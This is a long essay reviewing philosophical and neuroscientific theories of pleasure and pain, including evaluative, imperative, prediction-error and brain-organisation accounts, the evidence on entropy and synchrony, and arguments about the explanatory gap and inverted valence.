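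A common objection is that people can evaluate something in the same way and yet feel differently about it. *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina, 2020) gives the example of a general and a saint applauded by crowds. Both feel proud, but the general enjoys his pride, while the saint is mortified because he thinks a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint also evaluates his own pride as bad. He gives a similar explanation of misery that does not seem to be about anything. On his account, a depressed person looks at a blue sky, feels no joy, and registers the lack of joy as bad.

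These replies are plausible, but a theorist who can always add another evaluation can explain any feeling, just as a predictive theorist can by adding levels. This problem is less serious for Carruthers because biologists can often work out what is good for an animal without knowing how it feels, though this helps more with burns and food than with a saint's pride.

### Commanding less of something

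Imperativists say that the unpleasantness of a pain is a command, and they use this to explain how it motivates people. The sight of an apple leads someone to reach for it only if she wants an apple, but the unpleasantness of a burn seems to move her to act without any further desire.

They disagree about what the command concerns. Martínez (2021) argues in *Imperative Transparency* that it concerns the body, so George's pain includes a command to get rid of the disturbance in his hand. The philosopher Colin Klein proposes a separate command to have less of the burning sensation. Barlassina and Hayward object that a smoker can have an urge to feel smoke in her throat while she is already feeling it, and still not enjoy it. In their own theory, the command is part of the pain and applies to all of it, so its content is "less of me".

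Martínez's view has difficulty explaining why people take painkillers. A painkiller does nothing for a burnt hand, so a command to repair the hand gives a person no reason to take one. Martínez compares pain to spam. It keeps repeating a request that the person has already dealt with or cannot fulfil, taking up attention and disturbing sleep, so it makes sense to silence it. Barlassina and Hayward reply that people want to be rid of pain immediately, before they try to treat the injury. Martínez answers that people with a fear of spiders also quickly look away from pictures of them, but no psychologist concludes that seeing a spider is a command to stop seeing it.

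This explains why people avoid pain, but it makes pain seem like little more than a nuisance. *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* describes a torturer who promises to stop after two minutes, repair the victim's tooth and erase the memory. The victim is too tough to be frightened, but the two minutes still seem bad for them, and the obvious reason is how the pain feels. This is also a problem for evaluativists if the pain represents only the tooth as bad.

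The command "less of me" easily explains why people take painkillers, but it is harder to see why such a command would evolve. Martínez compares it to a machine that Marvin Minsky invented and Claude Shannon built, whose only function was to switch itself off. He argues that a pain that ends itself helps an animal only if ending it also protects the body, in which case the command's biological function concerns the body after all. Barlassina admits that he does not know why evolution would add such commands to urges like hunger, which already direct an animal toward what it needs.

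Carruthers also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the command "less of me" should make them look away. An imperativist could reply that curiosity can outweigh this command, just as a marathon runner's ambition can outweigh the pain of running.

### Whether commands can explain pleasure

Martínez's theory has trouble distinguishing pleasure from displeasure. He associates pleasure with commands to get more of something and displeasure with commands to get less. Severe hunger is unpleasant, but it seems to include a command to get more food. Martínez could describe this as a command to have less of an empty stomach, but Barlassina and Hayward point out that the two descriptions amount to the same thing. The choice of wording should not determine whether hunger counts as pleasant or unpleasant.

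Tom Cochrane, in *3. Pain and pleasure*, makes the related objection that a command to get more cannot be enough for pleasure. Someone can have a strong urge to get something good while having none of it, and this yearning is usually unpleasant. Barlassina and Hayward can answer that "more of me" is always part of an experience the person is already having. Someone who yearns for a drink has a command to get a drink, but not yet the pleasant experience of drinking that would include "more of me".

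### Registering success or failure

Cochrane's own theory, in *The Emotional Mind* (2019), is that valence represents both an organism's striving and the result. Pleasure represents success, when an organism is seeking something good and has some of it, and pain represents failure, when it is trying to avoid a harm that is still present. George's pain is unpleasant because his brain registers both that he is trying to escape the heat and that the heat is still there.

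He proposes a formula for the intensity of the feeling:

affect = response × object

"Response" is the detected strength of the effort to approach or avoid something, and "object" is the detected amount of benefit or harm. If George's response is 8 and the harm is 0.5, the intensity is 8 × 0.5 = 4. When he pulls his hand out and the harm falls to 0.1, the intensity falls to 0.8. If either quantity is zero, he feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant. This would fit pain asymbolia, in which the response is often missing.

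The formula seems to give the wrong answer for yearning. The response is strong, but the good thing is absent, so the formula gives an intensity of zero. Cochrane could count the lack of the good thing as a harm. A thirsty person's effort to drink would then produce displeasure in proportion to the remaining thirst and pleasure in proportion to the water already drunk. This avoids the problem with rewording, because the balance between pleasure and displeasure depends on how far the effort has succeeded, no matter how the effort is described.

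A reader of Cochrane's article objected that the formula leaves out expectations, which affect how happy people feel in gambling games. Cochrane replied that happiness in those games may not be the same as pleasure. He also accepted that expecting a benefit or harm could have the same effect as detecting one, and that comparing expectations with results might change the intensity. The formula is therefore a first approximation, and he still hopes experiments will confirm it.

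### A test for descriptions and commands

Carruthers thinks neuroscience favours evaluations over commands. If valence were a command, he would expect it in regions that plan actions or maintain goals. Researchers mostly find it elsewhere, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which they usually describe as representing value. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, reply that the command "less of this" specifies what to achieve, not how, so it need not be in a region that plans movements. They add that the command is not yet a goal, because a marathon runner can get it and still keep the goal of finishing.

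They propose a more general test. If a signal carries more information about the world than about behaviour, it is probably a description. If it carries more information about behaviour, it is probably a command. They apply this to a 1976 study by Mower, in which people's ratings of warm and cold stimuli depended on their own body temperature. A simplified version with a bath shows how the argument works:

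| Body | Water | Feeling | Effect on body temperature | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hot | Cold | Pleasant | Nearer normal | Stays in |
| Too hot | Hot | Unpleasant | Further from normal | Gets out |
| Too cold | Hot | Pleasant | Nearer normal | Stays in |
| Too cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Further from normal | Gets out |

Suppose the four cases are equally likely. If we learn only that the bath is pleasant, there is still a 50% chance that the water is hot and a 50% chance that the bather is too hot. The feeling carries no information about either temperature alone, but it predicts behaviour perfectly. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that valence is a command.

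However, the feeling also perfectly predicts whether the bath will bring the bather's temperature nearer to normal. Martínez and Barlassina reply that this is an artificial combination of two conditions, "cold body and hot water, or hot body and cold water", and that brains do not usually represent such combinations. This reply is weak, because getting nearer to a normal temperature is a single property that matters to the body. Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward is based on properties of this kind.

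In the table, valence carries as much information about what is good for the body as about behaviour. By Martínez and Barlassina's own test, a signal like this is both a description and a command, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation. Carruthers argues that imperativists have to accept at least that valence is both, and that the command is then unnecessary because the description explains choice and learning by itself. Real feelings don't fit the table as neatly, since people enjoy things that harm them and turn down things they would enjoy. To find out whether valence is more closely related to what is good for the body or to behaviour, researchers would need to measure both relationships across many kinds of feeling.

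### Content versus organisation

Suppose two people have had the same worrying symptoms for months, and then one learns that the cause is harmless while the other learns that it is fatal. Both now have an explanation for symptoms that had confused them. If both brains become more organised by the same amount and at the same rate, a simple change theory predicts that both people feel equally good. A content theory predicts that the first person is relieved and the second is devastated, because their brains represent very different futures.

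Hebb could have replied that the fatal news would disrupt plans and expectations, so the two brains would not gain organisation equally. This may be true, but researchers would have to measure the disruption independently of the patient's distress.

Content theories also allow feelings to be mistaken. Phantom limb pain can represent damage in a hand that no longer exists, and an opioid in the right part of a rat's brain can make sugar seem better than it is. A gain in organisation, by contrast, is not true or false. Content theories can also explain why silent strokes do not hurt, because a stroke can disrupt brain activity without the brain representing the damage as bad. A steady toothache is easier to explain as well, because the brain can keep representing the tooth as damaged.

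The chord that becomes dull is harder for content theories to explain, because the sound is no worse for the listener than before. An evaluativist could say that the chord was valuable only while the listener had something to learn from it. This would bring evaluativism close to the view that pleasure comes from reducing prediction error.

### Whether falling prediction error is a kind of content

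A prediction is always about something, so a prediction error has content too. It might represent a bath as 4 °C warmer than expected. But in Joffily and Coricelli's theory, valence depends on how fast free energy is falling, and free energy can fall without anything in the brain representing the fall.

Their model also uses valence to adjust the learning rate, so a brain that worked this way would need a signal that tracked the fall in prediction error. By Carruthers's standard, that signal would represent the brain's predictions as improving. The theory is a content theory if valence is this signal, but closer to an organisational theory if valence is the fall itself. Researchers could in principle test which it is by triggering the signal while prediction error stayed constant. If people then felt better, that would be some evidence that valence is the signal.

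Even if valence is the signal, the theory does not become evaluativism, because both hospital letters improve the patients' predictions. The theory still has to take into account what the patients want.

In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Berg (2026) identifies valence with prediction error relative to a system's goals. To learn, he argues, a system needs to know both the size of an error and which way to change. An unexpected windfall produces a large error and feels good because it serves a goal. A large penalty that someone fully expected produces almost no error, but feels bad because it frustrates a goal.

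The formula that Berg gives for this evaluation in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and penalties, does not fit his second example:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the future rewards the system expected before and after the event. *γ* sets the weight given to later rewards. If someone fully expects a penalty of 10 and nothing after it, *V*(*s*) is −10, *r* is −10 and *V*(*s*′) is 0. The error is therefore −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0, and the penalty should feel neutral.

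Berg could instead compare the outcome directly with the goal. If the goal is to lose nothing, the result is −10, as his example requires. But this calculation doesn't involve a prediction and is closer to evaluativism than to Joffily and Coricelli's theory. Carruthers avoids the problem by separating valence from error. For him, valence represents how good or bad something is, while the error is the difference between that value and the expected one, and drives learning. A patient already certain that the illness was fatal would therefore learn nothing from the letter, but could still feel terrible on reading it.

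## Does feeling good follow gains in organisation?

Philosophers have long argued about whether pleasure is a state or a change. In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold Fowler, 1925), Socrates proposes that a living creature feels pain when its natural harmony breaks up and pleasure when the harmony returns. Hunger and thirst are breakdowns of this harmony, and eating and drinking are pleasant because they restore it. A creature undergoing neither process feels neither pleasure nor pain, and Socrates thinks the gods probably live like this.

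Socrates' theory links pleasure and pain to change, though mostly in the body. He considers the objection that everything is always changing, so nobody could ever be in a neutral state, free of both pleasure and pain. He answers that people don't notice most changes in their bodies, such as growth, and that only large ones cause pleasure or pain. He also argues that sick people have the most intense pleasures, because someone with a fever gets thirstier and enjoys a drink more. Cabanac's fasting volunteers, who liked the smell of orange syrup until they drank glucose, fit this idea well.

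Aristotle objected in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that many pleasures, such as enjoying a proof, a smell, a sight or a memory, restore nothing, because no pain came before them. He also argued that restoration can be quick or slow, whereas enjoying something cannot, even though a person can become pleased quickly. This second argument is not a problem for a modern theory that equates pleasure with a rate of change, because a rate has a value at every moment. A car can be travelling at 50 km/h right now, and it makes no sense to ask how quickly it is doing so.

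According to *Aristotle on pleasure and energeia* (2020), Aristotle held that when someone drinks, the body takes up water unconsciously, while the pleasure belongs to a conscious activity in another part of the animal. Even in drinking, then, pleasure would accompany restoration without being the same thing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato counted learning and smelling as the satisfaction of needs that people had not noticed. This could explain the mathematician's pleasure in finding a proof, but only if someone can identify the need without first asking what the person enjoys. The need is easier to identify for the proof than for the smell of a rose, since a psychologist could measure how uncertain the mathematician was before finding the proof.

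Aristotle's own view was that pleasure comes from exercising a capacity, such as sight, when it is in good condition and nothing impedes it. This is closer to a level theory, because the activity can continue equally well without improving. It has a similar problem, though, because a keen sense of smell works well on a bad smell but makes the experience more unpleasant. Aristotle could deny that this activity is excellent, but if "excellent" only means "enjoyable", the theory no longer explains enjoyment.

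### Contentment and pain that last

The encyclopedia suggests that the most common kind of pleasure is the background good mood of a cheerful person. Epicurus thought that an animal free from pain and distress has as much pleasure as it can have. Both ideas are hard to explain with a simple change theory, which implies that a steady state feels neutral. Van de Cruys suggests that steady progress produces a diffuse sense of well-being. This may explain why someone absorbed in a task feels good, but it works less well for someone sitting contentedly in the garden after work.

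In *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, a meditator called Arnold says that quick movements of thoughts and images disappear when he enters jhana, leaving stillness. Other meditators say that concentrating on the breath produces joy and calm, which then help them concentrate.

A change theorist could reply that the absorption is still deepening. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. In that study, ten experienced practitioners on a retreat reported that their sensory experience faded further at each of the first four stages of jhana. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask meditators to hold a single stage for half an hour and rate its pleasantness every few minutes.

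Chronic pain is harder for change theories to explain. In 2006 Marwan Baliki and colleagues scanned people with chronic back pain while they continuously rated their pain. The insula and several other regions became active while the pain was increasing, but the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain between the hemispheres, was more active while the pain was high and steady. The brain therefore seems to respond to both changes in pain and its level, and people still rate steady pain as pain.

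In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported on four people with severe nerve pain who had electrodes in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex. The patients rated their pain several times a day for months. The researchers could predict a patient's ratings mainly from sustained activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, whereas brief painful heat produced shorter-lived responses. This fits poorly with Balduzzi's prediction that constant signals are not felt, although the electrodes did not record the signals coming from the body.

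Neither study measured organisation. Son Ta Dinh and colleagues came closer in 2019, when they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 101 people with chronic pain and 84 people without it. Activity in the patients' frontal regions was more synchronised at some frequencies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pain were a loss of synchrony. The difference was slight, though, and a computer that used the recordings to tell patients from healthy people was right only 57% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

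Hebb could reply, as with the toothache, that the pain keeps interrupting other brain activity even if its own pattern is organised. Researchers using a recording of the whole brain would then have to distinguish the pain's pattern from the patterns it interrupts.

Depression raises a different problem for Hebb's theory. Many depressed people go over the same failures again and again. According to the theory, a train of thought this familiar should take short cuts and become dull, and a painful one should break up and become less likely to recur. Rumination is both familiar and painful, yet it persists. The theory fits the loss of interest in depression better, because a person whose brain develops no new sequences should find everything flat.

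Pessimists are a puzzle for prediction-error theories because their predictions often come true. According to these theories, someone who correctly expects every day to be bad has little error to reduce and should feel neutral. The reply that the person still expects, at some deeper level, to be well and among friends has the same weakness here as in the example of the friend at the door.

### Putting a number on organisation

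To test these theories on brain recordings, researchers need a number for *O*, the degree of organisation. Many of the numbers they have tried are measures of entropy, or how varied and unpredictable a signal is. The best-known formula is Claude Shannon's:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of each value the signal can take. If a signal is high half the time and low half the time, *H* is 1 bit. If it is high 90% of the time, *H* is 0.47 bits. Another measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, counts the new patterns a computer finds as it reads through the recording, so it is low for a signal that keeps repeating.

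The two measures can give different results. Half the digits in the string 0101010101 are ones, so its Shannon entropy, calculated digit by digit, is as high as possible. Its Lempel–Ziv complexity is low because the same pair of digits repeats.

Measures of entropy disagree on real data too. In *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy*, McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues (2026) compared 14 measures that earlier studies had used to show that psychedelic drugs increase brain entropy. They took 121 scans of 28 healthy people before and after a dose of psilocybin. Five measures consistently rose with the drug's effects, eight showed no consistent effect, and one gave mixed results. The measures were only weakly correlated with one another.

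Sample entropy, which reflects how hard it is to predict a signal from its recent past, changed in different directions at different timescales. It rose in seven of 17 brain networks when the researchers used every time point, but fell in 14 when they averaged the signal over longer stretches. Both results depended partly on how they cleaned the data. Still, a brain could well become less orderly from one moment to the next and more orderly over longer periods, so a theorist has to specify the timescale as well as the measure.

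Lower entropy also doesn't always mean more organisation. White noise has very high entropy and no structure, but a signal that repeats itself exactly has low entropy and little structure too. Hebb's phase sequences, in which many cells fire at different but coordinated times, lie between the two. In *The entropic brain today*, Carhart-Harris (2026) calls the kind of complexity that entropy measures type 1 and the structured kind type 2. He acknowledges that no measure of type 2 complexity yet tracks conscious states as reliably as Lempel–Ziv complexity does.

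*The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) proposes measuring how rich an experience is by how far the brain's beliefs have moved from what they were before, which is the complexity term in the formula for free energy. Suppose the householder with the wet floor thinks there is a 50% chance that the pipe has burst, and then a plumber tells her for certain. Whether or not the pipe has burst, the entropy of her belief falls from 1 bit to 0, and the complexity of the change is 1 bit. A theorist who used either number to explain valence would therefore have to predict that the two answers feel the same. The paper's proposal is not about valence, so this is no objection to it.

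### High entropy in bliss and panic

Carhart-Harris introduced the entropic brain hypothesis in 2014. The current version is that brain entropy tracks how broad or expansive an experience feels. He advocates the hypothesis, but the evidence he has collected is useful here because the high-entropy states it covers differ so much in how they feel.

| State | How it usually feels | Brain entropy |
|---|---|---|
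| Jhana | Blissful or calm | High |
| Awe | Mostly good | High |
| Mania | Often elated, sometimes irritable | High |
| Psychedelic state | Anywhere from blissful to terrifying | High |
| Panic and acute stress | Bad | High |
| Early psychosis | Often frightening | High |
| Deep sleep or anaesthesia | Little or no experience | Low |

In one study that Carhart-Harris cites, THC, the main active ingredient in cannabis, also raised brain entropy, with larger increases at higher doses. The increases went with psychotic symptoms such as disorganised thinking, so entropy can rise without pleasure. Pleasure can probably also increase without a rise in entropy, because stimulants commonly improve people's mood, yet two of them, methylphenidate and methamphetamine, did not significantly increase entropy in other studies.

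*An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026) pooled 11 sets of brain scans. McGill University's *How psychedelic drugs change the brain* reports that these included more than 500 scans of 267 people, and that psilocybin, LSD, DMT, mescaline and ayahuasca all had a similar effect on the brain. These drugs don't reliably make people miserable, but some people do have bad trips, which suggests that the loosening of normal patterns is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself.

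The changes do track the strength of the experience. In McCulloch and colleagues' study, one measure of the spatial complexity of brain activity had a correlation of 0.52 with how intense people said the drug's effects were. The DMT results of Vohryzek and colleagues were also linked to intensity rather than valence.

Carhart-Harris also reports that when people took psilocybin in a supportive setting, those with larger increases in entropy had larger improvements in well-being a month later. A follower of Hebb might say that the drug disrupts old patterns and lets new ones grow. That could explain the improvement over the following weeks, but not why the same disruption is wonderful for one person and horrible for another while it is happening.

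Studies of meditators come closer to testing whether pleasantness follows organisation. *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation* (Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of one person with over 23,000 hours of practice. Lempel–Ziv complexity was higher in jhana than during control tasks, and the brain measures were related to the meditator's ratings, especially of bliss. This is the most direct evidence for a link, but it comes from a single expert, whose attention and sensory awareness changed along with the bliss.

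Mago and colleagues used a better control, because their ten participants also practised ordinary mindfulness of breathing. Lempel–Ziv complexity was higher in jhana than in mindfulness (a regression coefficient of 0.53), and three related measures gave the same result. Brain activity was also less chaotic in jhana, meaning that similar brain states took longer to drift apart. The activity was therefore both more varied and more stable, so it cannot be placed on a single scale from order to disorder. This fits Kringelbach and Berridge's suggestion that well-being depends on flexible coordination, but the study compared two kinds of meditation, not pleasant and unpleasant states.

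While participants in the same experiment meditated, they heard sequences of vowels that occasionally broke a pattern. The brain's response to the odd vowels was larger in jhana, although the researchers had expected it to be smaller. Many neuroscientists interpret this response as a prediction error signal. The result therefore counts against the idea that jhana is blissful because the brain stops registering errors, but not against Joffily and Coricelli's theory, which is about how fast errors fall.

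Meditation does not support a general rule that more entropy feels better. The review *Meditation and complexity* found that complexity tends to be higher during meditation than at rest, but that people with long experience have lower complexity when they are not meditating. If the rule were true, years of practice should make ordinary life less pleasant. Depression is also evidence against the rule. In 2012 Méndez and colleagues compared 20 depressed people with 19 healthy people and found higher Lempel–Ziv complexity in the depressed group, which fell after successful treatment.

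Synchrony is no better as a general measure of feeling good. Yang and colleagues also calculated how closely activity at neighbouring points in their meditators' brains rose and fell together. During jhana, this local synchrony decreased in frontal regions and increased in sensory regions at the back. Greater equanimity was associated with less synchrony in the right hippocampus, a structure important for memory, but was not associated with synchrony across the whole brain.

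Ordinary emotions have had less attention. For *Optimizing Complexity Measures for fMRI Data* (2013), researchers scanned people watching an episode of the TV series *Lost*. They divided the episode into 15 ten-minute segments and found that the complexity of brain activity was strongly associated with ratings of its emotional content, slightly more with valence than with arousal. But the segments overlapped, so they provide far fewer than 15 independent observations, and anything else that changed gradually during the episode could have produced the association.

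### Seizures

In a seizure, large groups of neurons fire in abnormal synchrony. If pleasure depended on synchrony alone, seizures should be among the most pleasant experiences people have. On Hebb's theory, they should be unpleasant, because they disrupt the timing of normal activity.

The most violent seizures are no test of either prediction, because the person is unconscious. Carhart-Harris notes that brain entropy is low during this unconscious stage. Focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, provide better evidence because the person often stays aware. Most of them cause no strong emotion. When they do, the emotion is usually fear, which fits Hebb's theory better.

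But a few people have ecstatic seizures, in which they feel intense bliss and certainty. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described one in *The Idiot*. The neurologist Fabienne Picard and her colleagues have linked these seizures to the front part of the insula, and electrical stimulation there has reproduced the feeling in a few patients. Seizures that cause fear often involve the amygdala instead. Circuit theories would predict this difference, because they hold that it matters which cells fire.

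An organisational theorist has to find another difference between the two kinds of seizure. A symmetry theorist could predict that ecstatic seizures produce more harmonious activity across the rest of the brain. Researchers could test this using the electrodes that surgeons often implant in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start.

Picard and her colleagues have proposed that the seizure stops the insula from signalling prediction errors (mismatches between the expected and actual state of the body), and that the person experiences the absence of error as certainty and bliss. On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, though, the bliss should occur only while the errors are disappearing. If it lasts as long as the errors are absent, it depends on the level of error rather than on its change. Patients could help to settle this by rating their feelings continuously while a doctor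 stimulates the insula for several seconds.

### Things that are easy and things that are new

Much milder pleasures are useful because experimenters can control their causes. In 2001 Piotr Winkielman and John Cacioppo showed people pictures of everyday objects and made some slightly easier to recognise. People's smiling muscles became more active within a few seconds of seeing the easier pictures. This fits a level theory in which smooth brain activity is pleasant. A content theorist can also explain it by saying that the brain treats ease as a sign that something is familiar and therefore safe.

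In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles on repeated exposure and found that, on average, liking rose with the first exposures and then fell. If ease were all that mattered, people would prefer the simplest things and never tire of them.

*Emotional Responses to Auditory Hierarchical Structures is Shaped by Bodily Sensations* (2025) describes an experiment with sequences of sounds that varied in local and global complexity. Listeners gave the lowest ratings to sequences that were simple at both levels. They preferred more local complexity when global complexity was low, and the least local complexity when global complexity was medium or high. They seem to have enjoyed some complexity, but not at both levels at once.

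This result fits Hebb's view that people like things that are only partly new. It fits equally well with the idea that people enjoy errors they can learn to reduce, or with a level theory in which pleasure peaks at a middling value of *O*. An experiment has to follow what happens from moment to moment to tell these explanations apart.

In 2019, Vincent Cheung and colleagues trained a statistical model on 80,000 chords from pop songs and used it to calculate how uncertain a listener should be before each chord and how surprising the chord then was. Their 39 listeners enjoyed a chord most when they were uncertain what would come next and the chord was unsurprising, or when they were fairly sure what would come next and heard something else.

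The first situation fits the theory that falling prediction error is pleasant, but the second does not, because the error suddenly increases. A defender could say that the listener makes sense of the surprising chord almost at once and enjoys that. This explanation, which Van de Cruys also gives for jokes, predicts that the pleasure begins slightly after the surprise. The experiment is valuable because the model calculated uncertainty and surprise independently of what the listeners enjoyed.

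### Which versions can survive

The simplest versions of this idea are wrong. Total brain entropy cannot determine valence, because it is high in both awe and panic. Synchrony in general cannot determine it either, if a fearful seizure is as synchronised as an ecstatic one. People can also lose organisation without pain, as in a silent stroke or when going under anaesthesia. And valence cannot simply be the rate of change of organisation, d*O*/d*t*, unless every steady pain turns out to involve a continuing change.

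Theorists can respond by changing what they count as organisation, sometimes with good reason. Hebb distinguished coordinated timing from mass synchrony in 1949, long before anyone used synchrony to test his theory, so his followers can fairly say that seizures are not highly organised in his sense. For the same reason, they need not treat entropy as the opposite of organisation.

A revised theory stays testable if someone can work out its predictions from the recordings without knowing how the person feels. The claim that pleasure depends on reducing errors faster than expected could pass this test, because researchers could ask people in advance how quickly they expect to learn something, or estimate the expected rate from their earlier learning. If theorists instead infer the expected rate from how the person feels, no result can count against the claim.

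Hebb's account of falling asleep cannot yet be tested, because someone scoring the recordings could not tell which kind of organisation to count. The claim that pain disrupts other activity also cannot be tested until someone specifies how to recognise a disruption.

The symmetry theory has a definite score, but its supporters do not treat that score as decisive. *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the consonance score for brain harmonics as an empirical measure of harmony in the mind, and a blind scorer could calculate it today. But if supporters respond to a low score during bliss by saying that the symmetry must be somewhere else, the theory is untestable in practice. The claim that agony is almost symmetrical is also untestable in practice until someone defines the flaw that makes it agony.

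Appeals to several levels of prediction are a milder case. Like Plato's unnoticed needs, they become testable once researchers specify them beforehand.

### Measurements that would decide

One experiment could test level and change theories together. Researchers would record brain activity while people repeatedly rate how pleasant they feel, and then fit the equation

*V* = *a* + *b*₁*O* + *b*₂*O*² + *c*(d*O*/d*t*)

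The terms with *b*₁ and *b*₂ represent the level of organisation and allow for pleasure to peak in the middle. The term with *c* represents change. To separate the effects of level and change, the researchers need two moments with the same *O*, one while it is rising and one while it is falling, as when a listener learns a chord and then forgets it. They could get both in one session by teaching people an unfamiliar musical scale and then a second scale that interferes with it.

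The researchers would have to choose the measure of *O*, and the period over which they calculate its rate of change, beforehand. They would also need separate ratings of pleasantness and intensity, because the psychedelic studies show that a measure can easily track one without tracking the other. A good check would compare pleasant and frightening minutes that the same person, on the same dose, rated as equally intense. If *O* and its rate of change were the same in both, this measure of organisation could not explain why some minutes were pleasant and others frightening.

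People with steady pain and implanted electrodes could provide recordings over weeks. If their pain stayed severe while d*O*/d*t* stayed close to zero, a change theory that used that measure would be false, whatever the value of *c*.

Two further experiments would compare organisational theories with their rivals. In the first, a laboratory version of the two patients' diagnoses, people would learn whether they had won or lost a sum of money, with equal chances of each. If brain organisation changed in the same way after both results, any difference in feeling would have to come from what the news meant to them. In the second, people would listen to music they enjoy after taking either a placebo or a drug that blocks opioid receptors. A circuit theorist would expect the drug to reduce their pleasure without altering *O* or its rate of change.

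## Could any account of organisation or function capture how pleasure feels?

Suppose researchers agreed on a measure of organisation, and its rate of change predicted how people feel in every case they tested, from toothaches to jokes. Some philosophers would say that the theory still leaves out how pleasure feels, and that any theory based on organisation or function has the same fault. They accept that organisation and valence could vary together, but deny that pleasure could be nothing more than a kind of organisation.

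### Why growth should feel good

In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine compared the statements "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres". The motion of molecules fully explains heat, including why a heated gas expands and why a pan gets hot on a stove. The firing of C-fibres may explain how an injury makes people pull away, but Levine thought it left unexplained why pain feels the way it does. He called this the explanatory gap.

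A change theory of valence leaves two such gaps. It doesn't explain why growing organisation should feel like anything, which is a problem for theories of every kind of experience. It also doesn't explain why growth should feel good and not bad, which is a problem specific to valence. In the formula *V* = *g*(d*O*/d*t*), theorists make *V* positive when organisation is growing because people report feeling good then. A scientist who had never felt anything could work out that a heated gas expands, but she could not work out from the definition of *O* whether *V* should be positive or negative when organisation grows.

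Hebb had a partial answer. In his theory, a developing train of thought persists and a disrupted one becomes less likely to recur. This connects growth with pursuit and disruption with avoidance, which is a reason to link growth with pleasure and disruption with pain. But it only explains behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such explanations "easy" because scientists know what kind of mechanism to look for, even when the search is very difficult. It remains unclear why a state that makes an animal continue what it is doing should feel good.

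Pleasure could be growing organisation even if nobody can see why, so the gap doesn't prove that the theory is false. To refute the identity claim, a critic has to show that pleasure could occur without growing organisation, or growing organisation without pleasure.

### Beings with reversed valence

In the Scientific American article *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, the philosopher Philip Goff describes "pain-pleasure inverts", who are physically just like us and behave like us but feel pleasure where we feel pain, and pain where we feel pleasure. A knife wound gives an invert great pleasure, which makes it scream and run away. Eating causes it agony, which makes it keep eating.

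An argument against the identity claim could use inverts as follows:

1. We can conceive of a being with our organisation and behaviour but reversed valence.
2. If we can conceive of such a being, it is possible.
3. If pleasure were a kind of organisation, such a being would be impossible, because it could not have the organisation without the pleasure.
4. Therefore pleasure is not a kind of organisation.

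The argument works equally well, or badly, with "function" or "activity in a hotspot" in place of "organisation".

Balduzzi accepts something like the third step. He writes that his theory would fail if an "experience invert" existed, and cites a 2025 article by Goff on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but have no experiences. But it is hard to see how anyone could find an invert. An invert with a burnt hand would rate the heat as extremely unpleasant, as other people do, and its brain scans would look normal. No experiment could therefore show that the theory fails in this way, so the dispute has to be about whether inverts are possible.

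Inverts are stranger than people with reversed colour experiences. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, discuss someone who sees ripe tomatoes the way other people see grass. When this person calls the experience "reddish", they are plausibly right, because the word refers to that experience in their language. But an invert that says "this experience is bad" while in bliss seems to be wrong, and it would be wrong in the same way about nearly everything it cares about.

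Goff admits that inverts seem nonsensical, but argues that anyone who finds zombies conceivable has already separated feeling from behaviour and should find inverts conceivable too. By the same argument, someone who is more confident that inverts are nonsense than that zombies make sense has a reason to reject the idea of zombies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took roughly this side, since he thought that separating feeling from behaviour made no sense.

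### Identities that need no explanation

Physicalists often reply that it is a mistake to ask why pleasure is a certain kind of brain process, just as it is a mistake to ask why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens or to expect a further reason why heat is molecular motion. Scientists accept an identity because it makes sense of the evidence.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that heat seems as if it could have turned out to be something other than molecular motion because people confuse heat with the sensation of heat, which something else could have caused. This explanation does not work for pain, he argued, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Mørch (2017), in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, cites a related point by the philosopher William Robinson, that identities between experiences and brain states seem unintelligible in a way that "water is H₂O" does not.

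Many physicalists accept that they have to explain this difference, and they usually do so by appealing to concepts. A person can think of a pain by attending to it, as "feeling like this", or can think of it as a certain kind of brain activity. Neither concept contains the other, so no amount of reasoning leads from one to the other, even if both refer to the same thing. On this view, the gap is between two ways of thinking about one thing. Mørch notes Chalmers's objection that the concepts we form by attending to our feelings then need explaining too.

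If the explanation works, the gap does not refute the identity claim. But the same reasoning would apply equally to the claim that pleasure is a *loss* of organisation, or that it is activity in a cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens. We would need other evidence to favour one of these claims over the rest.

### James's argument from evolution

William James observed in 1890 that pain generally accompanies what harms us and pleasure accompanies what benefits us. Suffocation, burns and poison are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained this by natural selection, and James agreed. He wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head under water would live for "four or five minutes".

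But James pointed out that this explanation works only if the enjoyment affects what the animal does. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences are side effects of brain activity and never influence behaviour. If so, natural selection could not have eliminated animals with the wrong feelings, and burning might just as well "give thrills of delight". James concluded that feelings have effects.

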